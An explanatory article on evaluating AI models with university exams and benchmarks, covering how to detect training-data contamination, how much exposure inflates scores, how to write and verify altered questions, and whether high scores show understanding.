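Outsiders can still look for signs of exposure in how a model behaves.

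Testers can check for exposure by comparing a model's scores on exams set before its training data ended with its scores on later ones. A large drop suggests that the model had seen the earlier exams, but the later exams may be harder or depend on newer facts. In the Maryland law exams, for example, o3 missed a recent Supreme Court decision. For university exams, the class average gives a rough correction for difficulty, so testers can check whether the model's lead over the students shrinks on the later exams. Later exams that reuse old questions would hide exposure, because the model may have seen those questions in training.

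One way to check whether a model has memorized a question is to give it the beginning and see if it writes the rest word for word. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, cut MATH questions off after 60% of the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Chinese mathematics model, completed 54.6% of them exactly, and Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. In one example, a related Qwen model saw only the first 40% of a question, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It correctly supplied the missing condition, that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and gave the right answer, 7.

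The same Qwen mathematics model completed only one of 272 MIT course problems collected from OpenCourseWare for Minerva. It may have hardly seen these problems in training, or it may have memorised their original wording. Contractors had rewritten the problems so that each made sense on its own, and a model that had memorised the original wording would fail to reproduce the new one. The test can also give false alarms when the ending of a question is easy to guess. For example, given 80% of each question, Qwen completed 5% of a set published after its release.

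Tests of this kind can also use the answer options. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites research in which some commercial models could fill in a wrong option that the testers had hidden, which is hard to do without having seen the question.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a stricter test of whether a model saw a benchmark in training. Four base models, which developers have not yet turned into chat assistants, were given some solved examples and a test question, then allowed to keep writing after they answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with their options and correct answers. It reproduced 34.6% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 6.9% of MMLU. DeepSeek's and Tencent's models reproduced no GPQA questions and under 0.1% of MMLU. An exact match is nearly conclusive evidence that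 the model saw the question in training, since none of that text was in the prompt, but a model that reproduces nothing may still have seen reworded copies.

**Public and private questions.** The benchmark's builders publish a random half of the questions and keep the rest secret. A model that does better on the public half has probably seen it. This is the cleanest comparison, but it takes many questions. With 300 in each half and scores near 60%, the gap would vary by chance with a standard error of

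$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{300}} = 0.04,$$

or 4 points, so a real 5-point gap could easily go unnoticed. Measuring it reliably would take about 770 questions in each half, more than CFE-Bench has in total. The two halves also need to be free of near-duplicates, or a model that has seen one half has partly seen the other.

A model usually gives a higher probability to text it has trained on. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten contamination detectors, most of which rely on this, on models they had deliberately contaminated. They measured how often each detector ranked a seen question above an unseen one, which random guessing would do 50% of the time. The best detector scored 89% at first. After a short round of reinforcement learning on clean questions, it fell to 80% and several others fell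 close to 50%, but the models kept most of their inflated benchmark scores. When the researchers instead contaminated models that had already been trained to reason, almost every detector was close to guessing.

A review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, concluded that no detection method is reliable across all kinds of contamination and stages of training. A negative result from one of these methods is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't seen an exam.

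### How much exposure raises a score

Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share $c$ of the questions and would get a share $p$ of the rest right. Its score is

$$c + (1-c)p.$$

If a model has memorized the answers to 20% of the questions ($c$ = 20%), it scores 52% when it would otherwise score 40%, and 92% when it would otherwise score 90%. Contamination therefore raises weak models' scores the most and makes models look more alike than they are.

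Wang and colleagues measured the effect on university-level questions. They trained small models on half of each test set, including the 272 MIT course problems and the 198 hardest GPQA questions:

| Model | MIT problems, clean | MIT problems, contaminated | GPQA, clean | GPQA, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 40.7% | 40.3% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.7% | 35.2% | 39.2% | 42.8% |
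| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 33.0% | 38.7% | 43.9% | 53.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 42.3% | 46.1% | 56.7% | 62.8% |

The gains range from about 4 to 9 points, enough to change the order of models in most rankings. They might have been larger with better training solutions. The researchers took these from a stronger model, which solved only 57% of the MIT problems in up to 64 attempts, and for the rest they trained on a wrong answer.

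Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, used invented programming tasks to isolate the effect of exposure. Each task had four options, and the correct one depended only on a private fact that nobody could work out from the question. Singh trained two copies of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared the copies on every task. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. Rewording the tasks reduced the gain only slightly, and changing their structure still left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points.

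Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on data containing up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. About 10 copies or fewer made little difference to scores, while around 100 copies brought them close to the maximum. But when the researchers reworded the questions or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero.

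The difference probably comes from what the models had to memorize. Singh's models needed a single fact, which is just as useful when the wording changes. Schaeffer's had to reproduce a whole solution and were far too small to do the mathematics themselves. The largest had 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while Qwen2.5-7B has about 7 billion. A capable model that has partly memorized a solution can work out the rest, so these results give little assurance that rewording an exam will stop a modern model from benefiting from having seen it in training.

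Scores are hard to correct afterwards, as the recent base models show. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every question the model had reproduced as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek's and Tencent's fell by only 1.5 and 1.3 points.

But ERNIE could presumably have answered many of those questions without having seen them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reproduced 80.1% of the questions, and counting those as wrong lowered its score from 91.2% to 17.2%. That means it correctly answered about 86% of the questions it had not reproduced, compared with 92% of those it had. This gap suggests a much smaller advantage from having seen the questions than the drop in score does, though the model may have seen reworded copies of the other questions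 too.

### When exposure makes little difference

Models can forget questions they saw in training, but repeated questions can still raise their scores. For *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, including both researchers from the Tübingen exam, inserted benchmark questions into training data and compared the results with those on 10,000 questions they had left out. When they trained a 774-million-parameter model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, four copies of each question raised its score from 49% to 65%.

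Many modern models train on over ten times as much data, and the advantage from seeing exam questions in training can then disappear. A 124-million-parameter model trained on 15 times the usual amount of data gained no measurable advantage from 12 copies of each question spread through the data. In another run, the researchers inserted up to 144 copies early in training. The advantage disappeared after the model trained on new text equal to five times the usual amount.

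They also tested a larger model, OLMo-7B, partway through its training. Training on four copies of each question raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain was gone after 13% of the remaining training.

Forgetting depends on the model continuing to train on new text. In these experiments, forgetting was incomplete when the model kept training on the same data, and questions scattered evenly through training had the strongest effect. A model probably forgets a problem set posted on one course website, but probably not a classic exercise with solutions on hundreds of sites. When contamination comes near the end of training, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model sees little new text afterward that could make it forget.

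The Minerva researchers also found little sign of memorisation. They changed the wording or the numbers in 20 MATH questions that their model had answered correctly, and its accuracy showed no consistent drop. That is a small sample from one model in 2022. Marks on newly written exams are better evidence about recent models. For example, o3 can't have earned its mark on a new thermodynamics exam in Kaiserslautern by remembering the solutions.

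### Unpublished questions, agreements and new exams

Testers can protect an exam by never publishing it. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes a stronger method: developers submit their model to a server that holds the questions, and see only the score. This works less well with commercial models that run on the company's own computers, because the tester has to send the questions to the company.

Keeping a benchmark private prevents outsiders from auditing it. If UGPhysics had been private, its faulty questions would probably still be distorting scores.

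Under a data use agreement, researchers get the questions if they promise not to post them or train on them. Outsiders can check the solutions, but the agreement binds only those who sign it, and one careless upload can make the questions public.

Yang and colleagues recommend that testers write a new exam for each evaluation and use it only once. This protects well against exact or reworded copies of the questions in the training data, but less well against similar questions. Bordt and von Luxburg thought ChatGPT's training data probably included questions similar to those on their exam, even though the exam was new. New exams also take time to write, tend to be short, and vary in difficulty from year to year.

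None of these measures helps if the model can find a solution by searching the web during the test, which is answer leakage rather than contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* makes the broader point that a private test set removes only one cause of inflated scores.

A tester can recover some openness by publishing the exam after the model has taken it. Bordt and von Luxburg did this, printing their whole exam with ChatGPT's answers and the markers' comments. Anyone can check the marking, but the exam can no longer be used as an unseen test for later models.

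## Writing, paraphrasing and checking new questions

Writing new exams takes time, so researchers who need many new questions often alter old ones or have a language model write them. A small edit can change a question's answer or make the question unanswerable, so checking the new questions is often harder than producing them.

### One problem and its variants

The MIT course Mathematics for Computer Science asks students to find a number $x$ in $\{0, 1, \dots, 112\}$ such that $11x \equiv 1 \pmod{113}$. In words, $11x$ must leave a remainder of 1 on division by 113. The usual method is Euclid's algorithm, a chain of divisions with remainder:

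$$113 = 10 \cdot 11 + 3, \quad 11 = 3 \cdot 3 + 2, \quad 3 = 1 \cdot 2 + 1.$$

Working backwards through the chain gives $1 = 4 \cdot 113 - 41 \cdot 11$. So $x = -41$ works, and adding 113 gives 72, which is in the required range.

| Type | Question | Answer | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Find $x$ in $\{0, \dots, 112\}$ with $11x \equiv 1 \pmod{113}$ | 72 | Euclid's algorithm |
| Paraphrase | Which whole number from 0 to 112, multiplied by 11, leaves remainder 1 on division by 113? | 72 | Same |
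| Numerical variant | Find $x$ in $\{0, \dots, 112\}$ with $13x \equiv 1 \pmod{113}$ | 87 | Same |
| Structural variant | Find $x$ in $\{0, \dots, 112\}$ with $x^{11} \equiv 1 \pmod{113}$ | 1 | Fermat's little theorem |
| Wholly new question | How many numbers from 0 to 120 have no factor in common with 121? | 110 | Counting |

A paraphrase changes the wording of a question but not the problem or its answer. A numerical variant changes the numbers and the answer, but the same method solves it. A structural variant looks like the original but needs a different method or has a different kind of answer. A new question shares only its topic with the original.

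The structural variant in the table moves the 11 into the exponent. By Fermat's little theorem, $x^{112} \equiv 1$ for every $x$ from 1 to 112. Since $112 = 10 \cdot 11 + 2$, the condition $x^{11} \equiv 1$ gives $x^2 \equiv 1$. Then $x^{11} = (x^2)^5 \cdot x \equiv x$, so $x$ must be 1. Someone who recognises the numbers and runs Euclid's algorithm gets the wrong answer, 72.

Changing the modulus to 121 breaks the original question. Both $11x$ and 121 are multiples of 11, so the remainder is also a multiple of 11 and can never be 1. "Find $x$" then has no answer, although "Is there such an $x$?" would be a good structural variant. If a program keeps the 11 and picks the modulus at random, about one question in 11 has no solution. If it picks both numbers at random from a wide range, about 39% of its questions have no solution, because two random whole numbers share a factor greater than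 1 with probability $1 - 6/\pi^2$.

Some alterations don't fit any of the four types. *EngiBench* includes versions of engineering problems reduced to their mathematics. The answer stays the same, but the question is easier because a student no longer has to work out the mathematics from the engineering description.

Software that compares texts can't reliably tell whether the original method still solves an altered question. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 PhD students write two altered versions of each of 279 hard competition problems, changing as little text as possible. The original method solves one version but not the other. One original asks for the probability that three people picked at random from a round table of ten sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the harder version, the three speak in a set order, and the second must sit next to both of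 the others. This happens in a third of the cases where the three sit in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/36. When the researchers used each altered problem to search for similar ones by meaning, the original nearly always came first for both versions.

### Templates and UGMathBench

A template is a program that picks random numbers, inserts them into fixed wording and calculates the answer. Many universities already use templates for online homework, so that students can't copy one another's answers.

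Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *UGMathBench* from such a system at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They took 5,062 undergraduate problems in 16 subjects, from arithmetic to abstract algebra, and generated three versions of each with different numbers. They excluded problems with images and problems that existed in only one version. On 100 randomly chosen problems, students had got 56.5% right on the first attempt and 96.1% by the last.

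*EngTrace* (2025) describes engineering templates in which a program redraws the values until the situation is physically possible. Some draws put the system into a different physical regime, with a different governing equation, so one template can produce variants that differ in structure as well as in numbers.

Three versions of each problem allow two scores. Average accuracy is the mean of the scores on the three versions. All-versions accuracy, which Xu and colleagues call effective accuracy, is the share of problems that the model gets right in all three:

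$$\text{average} = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + a_3}{3}, \qquad \text{all-versions} = \frac{\text{problems right in versions 1, 2 and 3}}{\text{all problems}}.$$

Suppose a model scores 80% on each of three versions of a set of problems. If its successes are independent, it gets all three versions right on $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$ of the problems. If it either has the method for a problem or lacks it, it solves the same 80% each time, so it gets all three right on 80%. A figure below 51% would require failures on one version to tend to go with successes on the others, which is hard to explain.

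| Model | Average accuracy | All-versions accuracy | If successes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 68.0% | 56.3% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 49.9% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2-Math-72B | 57.0% | 45.9% | 18.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.5% | 37.0% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.6% | 8.9% | 0.5% |

All these models date from 2024. The results are well above the independent case, and a simple model of slips explains the remaining gap fairly well. If o1-mini has a working method for a share $m$ of the problems and, when it has one, gets each version right with probability $r$, then $mr = 0.680$ and $mr^3 = 0.563$. Dividing the second equation by the first gives $r^2 \approx 0.83$, so $r \approx 0.91$ and $m \approx 0.75$.

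On this reading, o1-mini could solve about three quarters of the problems but made mistakes on roughly one in 11 versions of those. If so, it should get all three versions wrong in 58% of the problems where it gets at least one wrong. Xu and colleagues inspected 100 such problems and found that it got all three wrong in 56.

They call the difference between the two scores the reasoning gap, and treat a gap of zero as true reasoning with high robustness. This standard is strict, because a person who knows every method but makes an arithmetic slip in one answer out of ten would average 90% and get all three versions right on only 73% of the problems. Calculation errors were o1-mini's most common type of mistake.

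The gap is also an unreliable sign of contamination. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 5% to 20% of one version's questions, mixed with other mathematics exercises, its gap grew from 3.4 to 4.6 points, still below the 7.6 points of the ordinary Llama 3 8B in the table. All three versions are also public, with their answers, so a model could be trained on all of them. Xu and colleagues plan to address this by generating new versions once the best open models come close to the maximum score.

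### Rewriting by language models

Most course questions don't come with a template, so researchers often ask a language model to rewrite them. Paraphrases are easy to get this way. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a model to reword each of 53,966 benchmark questions in five ways, and the model refused only 31 of the questions, mostly because of explicit content.

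Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, made five variants of each of 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. Four of the five only rename the symbols. In a problem about the volume $V$ of a buoy with a fixed surface area, one variant renames $V$ "surfacearea". Renaming doesn't change the mathematics as long as no two quantities share a name, which a program can ensure, but a person would still find the misleading version harder to read.

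The fifth variant changes the setting and the answer but keeps the solution plan. A model breaks the official solution into steps and describes each step without its specific numbers and objects. It then swaps in a new starting object and carries the change through to a new question. For example, the buoy's two cones become one cone, and the best ratio of height to radius becomes about 1.55.

Five copies of o3 then judge each rewritten problem. A problem passes only after all five accept it in two consecutive rounds. If they disagree, the system repairs the problem and tries again, up to 15 rounds. Hao and colleagues calculate that a flawed problem has less than a one in ten billion chance of passing if each judge errs at most 4% of the time. But the calculation multiplies the judges' error rates, which is valid only if their errors are independent. Five copies of one model are likely to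 share misreadings, and when they all misread a problem, ten acceptances provide little more evidence than one. The researchers also checked 10% of the accepted problems by hand.

### Generation from old questions and lecture notes

In their study of MIT and Columbia courses, *A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems*, Drori, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also had Codex write new questions. They gave it a numbered list of questions from a course, cut off at a random point, and let it write the next one. They generated 130 questions this way, ten for each of seven courses and ten for each of six topics from the MATH competition set.

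They published 13 of these next to the most similar human-written question from the same course or topic, with a similarity score of up to 1. The four closest pairs score 0.87 or more:

- A cross product of two vectors, with new numbers (0.87). This is a plain numerical variant.
- "How many four-digit positive integers are there with hundreds digit 2?" The original has "thousands" (0.90). One word changes the answer from 1,000 to 900.
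- A combination of three vectors that gives (1, 2, 3), where the original asks for the zero vector (0.90). If the vectors are the rows of the matrix shown, (1, 2, 3) is itself one of them, and the question is trivial.
- The distance between (0, 0) and (3, 4), where the original has (0, 4) and (3, 0) (0.99). Both answers are 5, so a model that remembered the old answer would get the new question right.

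The other nine have similarities of 0.61 or less and look like different questions. But the comparison covers only the questions sampled from each course, so a "new" question could still be a standard textbook exercise.

At least one of the 13 is faulty. It asks for code to determine whether the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

is positive semidefinite. For symmetric matrices, this means that no eigenvalue is negative, or equivalently that $v^{\mathsf T} A v$ is never negative. This matrix isn't symmetric, and the two tests disagree. Its eigenvalues are 0 and 5, but $v = (2, -1)$ gives $v^{\mathsf T} A v = -2$.

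Drori and colleagues surveyed 15 students who had taken the MIT courses or their equivalents. Each student saw 60 questions, half of them written by Codex, and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one, whether it suited the course and how difficult it was. The students rated the two groups as similarly difficult and the human-written questions as slightly more suitable. They were evenly split on whether a person or a machine had written Codex's questions, but leaned towards the right answer for the human-written ones. The researchers concluded that students couldn't tell the two groups apart, but the answers on the human-written questions suggest that they could to a slight degree.

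The students did not solve the questions and spent a median of 40 minutes on all 60, or 40 seconds each. That is long enough to notice odd wording, but probably not to notice a matrix for which two definitions give different answers. The survey is therefore evidence that the questions look like course questions, but very weak evidence that they are sound.

A second study, *From Human Days to Machine Seconds* (Drori, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), took the same approach to 646 question parts from 12 machine learning finals at MIT, Harvard and Cornell. About 28% of the parts need an image. When the researchers put solved examples in the prompt, they took them only from earlier terms, as a student practising on past papers would. On three MIT finals that went online after the models' training, the models averaged 63.3 on the parts without images and students averaged 70.8, with the same staff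 marking both. The models' marks on the three finals match three different combinations of model and prompt in the full results, so 63.3 is not the average of any single system.

The researchers again generated questions and surveyed 15 students, each of whom saw 12 generated questions and the human-written ones most similar to them. This time the students couldn't tell them apart, judging 56.1% of the human-written questions and 55% of the generated ones to be human-written. They rated the generated questions a little easier (2.55 against 2.85 on a five-point scale) and about as suitable for a final exam (82.6% against 85.0%).

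Some of the new questions came from course notes. The researchers report that all 150 questions generated from a textbook were correct and had correct answers. But the example they print, generated from notes on combining several predictors, has an answer that would stop with an error. Its classification function averages the predictions for each data point, then looks for the largest value along a second dimension that the averages don't have.

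Later work uses newer models, and instructors have used the resulting questions in class. In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026), two small models wrote 378 multiple-choice questions from data science lectures, and instructors used 311 of them. In *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025), one model wrote questions from the syllabus and earlier homework or exams, and a second model critiqued its drafts over several rounds.

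### Questions that students write

Students in a graduate applied mathematics course at Harvard wrote a benchmark as homework. *HARDMath2*, by Roggeveen, Wang and colleagues, describes its 211 problems on approximate solutions to equations that have no exact solution. Each week, every student had to design at least one problem that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash could not solve. Students entered their problems in a shared spreadsheet, sent them to the model and revised any it solved.

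Each problem needed a machine-readable solution and a notebook comparing the approximate formula with a numerical solution. Other students checked the work. In an oral final exam, each student had to answer questions about a problem they had submitted.

The students found several reliable ways to make the models fail. They disguised a well-known equation by adding a term that a change of coordinates would remove. They added a complicated term that equals zero for the intended solution, which made the equation look unfamiliar without changing that solution. They also set initial conditions, because models often found the general solution and left its constants undetermined.

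In the researchers' tests, GPT-4o solved 4.2% of the problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.5%, o3 52.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking 60.1%. They excluded answers that their program couldn't read, which they say were rare. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to how the best current models would do.

*Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes how Peking University students built a benchmark in a similar way. They wrote the questions and grading criteria, looked for faults in one another's work and validated the answers.

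### Five checks and what they miss

**Same meaning.** This check applies to paraphrases. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses a program that accepts a paraphrase if it contains the same numbers as the original. The program catches a dropped or altered number, but it would also accept "find $x$ with $113x \equiv 1 \pmod{11}$", which has the same numbers as the MIT question but a different answer, $x = 4$.

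Other researchers check paraphrases with programs trained to detect whether one text implies another. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), a small model paraphrased 200 questions, and a paraphrase passed only if two such programs both found that it and the original implied each other. Most attempts failed this check. The programs were trained on ordinary sentences, so they may not detect when rewording weakens a mathematical condition.

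People don't always agree about meaning either. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) describes rewrites that had passed a set of rules and a review by GPT-4o. Two annotators then independently judged whether each of 240 rewrites was still the same task, and they agreed on 95%. For one type of rewrite they agreed on 91% of 80, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was only 0.34. Kappa was low because nearly all the rewrites were acceptable, so the annotators would have agreed on most of them by chance. The figures are consistent with both annotators rejecting about two of the 80 and disagreeing about seven.

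A paraphrase can also keep a question's meaning but change its difficulty. For example, asking for "the multiplicative inverse of 11 modulo 113" tells the student which concept to use.

A question must be solvable, which means it contains enough information and its conditions don't contradict one another. Model judges are unreliable at checking this. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) describes an audit of generated school mathematics problems in which a panel of three small models accepted problems with contradictions, missing diagrams or no correct option. The panel also rejected sound problems, including some whose answer was an undefined slope. A judge like that might well reject "Is there an $x$ with $11x \equiv 1 \pmod{121}$?", even though the question has a correct answer, which is no.

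Some questions in UGMathBench can be solvable for students but not for a model. Xu and colleagues inspected 300 versions of problems that o1-mini had failed at least once, and found that 19 had long tables or relied on variables defined in an earlier problem. If the problems that o1-mini never failed have no such faults, about 2.7% of the benchmark is affected.

A template recomputes the answer automatically, but its program may rest on an assumption that the new numbers violate. For example, a template for the MIT question might calculate the inverse of 11 modulo $n$ as $11^{n-2}$, which Fermat's little theorem justifies when $n$ is prime. For 113 it correctly gives 72. For 121 it gives 0, although no inverse exists, and for 112 it gives 9, although the right answer is 51. Running the program again would repeat the mistake, but substituting 9 into the question would expose it, since $11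 \times 9 = 99$, which is not 1 modulo 112.

*RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires a formal proof of each new question's answer. One model alters a problem, a second translates it into the proof-checking language Lean, and a third searches for a proof of the answer, which Lean then checks. On problems from MATH, all the questions that passed this procedure had correct reference answers, compared with 80% and 81% for two earlier methods in which a model rewrites the question, and 87% for a third that turns each problem into a template.

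Lean checks only the formal version, though, so a mistranslated question can still have a valid proof. To catch mistranslations, the researchers ask a model three times whether the formal version matches the original. They turn off the model's randomness, so its three replies will usually be identical.

**Agreement between solutions.** If several independent solutions reach the same answer, the question is probably clear and the answer probably right. For *SAND-Math* (2025), a model solved each of 23,437 generated questions several times, and the researchers kept the 17,578 on which all its answers agreed. Solutions from one model aren't fully independent, so they can all contain the same mistake.

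Disagreement over answers is useful for finding unclear questions. For *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI* (2026), researchers made sets of physics problems that share an underlying solution but differ in setting, and had language models answer them before any student did. In two case studies, the models' answers helped identify ambiguous wording and conditions that were easy to overlook.

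Huang and colleagues had a second annotator check every altered problem. They also rechecked each problem on which o1-mini's answer differed from theirs. This recheck catches many errors with little extra work, but it misses any problem on which the model and the annotators made the same mistake.

The quality of a review depends on its criteria. *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models* (2026) criticises a study that found over 90% of generated engineering questions usable, because its raters scored them from 1 to 5 with no explanation of what the scores meant. Reviewers also miss small errors. A sample problem in the HARDMath2 paper's appendix is missing a prime, so a term in the derivative $y'$ appears as a term in $y$, changing the equation. The solution below it uses the correct equation.

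### Rejection rates and selection bias

*Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) describes data science courses whose instructors typically had to generate at least 15 questions to get five good ones. The discarded questions had faults such as wrong answers, invented concepts, hints that gave the answer away and wrong options that nobody would choose. In *Self-hosted Lecture-to-Quiz* (2026), a local model wrote 120 questions from short notes on entropy, and only two attempts failed the automatic checks.

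| Pipeline | What it makes | Deciding check | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* | Paraphrases | Two programs that compare meaning | 36% of attempts, 69% of questions |
| Zhou and colleagues | Variants of MATH problems | Formal proof | 59% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Variants of school arithmetic problems | Formal proof | 88% |
| *SAND-Math* | New mathematics questions | All answers agree | 75% |
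| Hao and colleagues | Rewritten Putnam problems | Five model judges, with repairs | 100% |
| *Self-hosted Lecture-to-Quiz* | Quiz questions from notes | Automatic rules | 98% of attempts |
| *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* | Quiz questions from notes | Instructor's judgement | At most 33% |

The last two rows describe similar tasks, and the difference between them probably comes more from the checks than from the models. Automatic rules can confirm that a question has four different options and one marked answer, but an instructor also considers whether the question is worth answering. A low rejection rate may therefore mean only that the check is easy to pass.

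Strict checks tend to remove hard questions. Zhou and colleagues considered harder competition problems but left them out because their prover so rarely succeeded on them. Requiring solvers to agree has a similar effect. Suppose half of the generated questions are easy, with a 95% chance that the model solves each one, and half are hard, with a 60% chance. If the researchers keep a question only when three independent attempts are all correct, they keep 86% of the easy questions and 22% of the hard ones. Hard questions then make up only a fifth of the set.

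Keeping the questions that models fail, by contrast, raises the share with wrong reference answers. Suppose 5% of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer and a model solves 80% of the sound ones. It fails 190 sound questions and nearly all 50 faulty ones, so about 21% of the questions it fails are faulty, up from 5% of the full set. The generated exams in the 2025 field study carry this risk because the system kept the ten questions that the model judge rated hardest, and the judge may rate a question hard because it is confusing.

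*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) used model errors to find faulty multiple-choice questions. The researchers inspected the roughly 10% of questions that at least 31 of 36 models got wrong, and removed those with ambiguous wording or more than one correct answer.

Selecting questions that models fail also distorts comparisons between models. For the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), researchers looked for problem sets from spring 2025 courses and removed questions that almost every model solved, which lowers all the scores. The HARDMath2 students tested their problems mainly against Gemini 2.0 Flash and kept revising them until it failed. Its 8.5% score is therefore low partly by design and can't fairly be compared with DeepSeek V3's 18.9%.

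## Whether a high score shows understanding

Even a new, sound and correctly marked exam records only answers. A lecturer who says that a student understands thermodynamics means something more than the mark, and people often draw the same conclusion about a model with a high score. Their argument has three premises:

1. Nobody passes this exam without understanding the subject.
2. The model passed.
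3. The model had no other way to get the answers.

Therefore, the model understands the subject.

Whether the model passed depends on which questions it answered, how many attempts it had and who marked the answers. The claim that nobody passes without understanding is based on long experience with students, so it accounts only for methods students can use. A model may have other methods, such as recalling solutions from its training data or using clues in a question's wording.

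*AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, a Science News article by Ananya, describes a language test whose wording can reveal the answer. In one item, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A model can choose the roof just because people write about repairing roofs more often than repairing trees. RoBERTa, an early language model, scored over 80% on some versions of the test. It still got at least 60% right when researchers turned the sentences into nonsense, while guessing would give 50%.

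The most discussed alternative to understanding is pattern matching, which means repeating the steps used on similar earlier questions without checking that they apply. For example, adding 27 + 62 with the usual base-10 steps gives 89, which isn't a valid number in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. The correct base-9 answer is 100, because 7 + 2 is nine, written 10, and the carried 1 makes the next column nine as well. GPT-4 did better than chance on base-9 sums like this, but much worse than in base 10.

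Understanding can mean performing reliably when a problem changes. A student who understands $11x \equiv 1 \pmod{113}$ in this sense can solve it with other numbers, notices that there is no solution when 121 replaces 113, and doesn't use Euclid's algorithm when the 11 becomes an exponent. Understanding can also mean having the right concept of an inverse and using it to reach the answer. Instructors can't observe this directly in students either, so they infer it from explanations, working and consistency.

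A student who understands the material can still make careless mistakes, and a large enough table of stored answers would perform reliably without understanding any of it.

### What exams assume about mistakes

Mancoridis and colleagues turned the claim that nobody passes without understanding into a condition that researchers can test. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels every relevant statement or example as valid or invalid. One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct, and $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that

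$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S \quad \text{implies} \quad f = f^*.$$

A person who answers every question in a keystone correctly therefore interprets the concept correctly. A model whose interpretation lies outside $F_h$ can answer them all correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

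"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to use each concept by judging whether an example fitted it, writing a new example, or editing one. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

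After defining a concept correctly, models still got 40% of both the writing and the editing tasks wrong. They also judged about 28% of examples incorrectly, where guessing would get 50% wrong (a reported rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing).

Reciting a definition is weak evidence of understanding in students too, and few exams rely on it. To address this, the researchers also tried crediting a model with a concept only if it answered several "use" questions correctly as well. With this stricter standard, performance on further questions improved only modestly. The researchers did not report people's scores on the same tasks. They defended the tasks' difficulty with examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make.

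A second test bears more directly on understanding. A model writes an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and has to classify it in a separate conversation. A student with a consistent misconception would still give matching answers. On a scale where 0 means no contradictions and 1 means as many as guessing would produce, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04.

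Most models did worse on the third test, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better. Each model wrote new questions related to an MMLU question it had answered correctly, then answered them and marked its own answers. The marks were wrong about 31% of the time, and o3-mini did slightly worse than average. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding. But the test also asks the model to write a slightly incorrect answer, and counts it as a failure if the model later accepts that answer. Some of those failures may mean only that the model followed an odd instruction badly.

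### Right answers with wrong reasons

Students can guess the right option without knowing why it is right, so many exams ask them to show their working. *CLR-Bench* (Dong, Hong and colleagues, 2024) likewise required 40 models to give both an answer and a reason for each of 1,018 questions from 16 college subjects in computer science and AI. GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations under experts' guidance.

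GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.31% for answers alone and 39.00% for answers with reasons. Dong and colleagues concluded that models tend to guess. The results by question type are more complicated:

| Question type | Questions | Answer alone | Answer with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, one right option | 217 | 82.5% | 51.7% |
| Multiple choice, several right options | 111 | 78.4% | 46.0% |
| True/false | 316 | 63.9% | 49.5% |
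| Fill in the blank | 105 | 50.5% | 51.4% |
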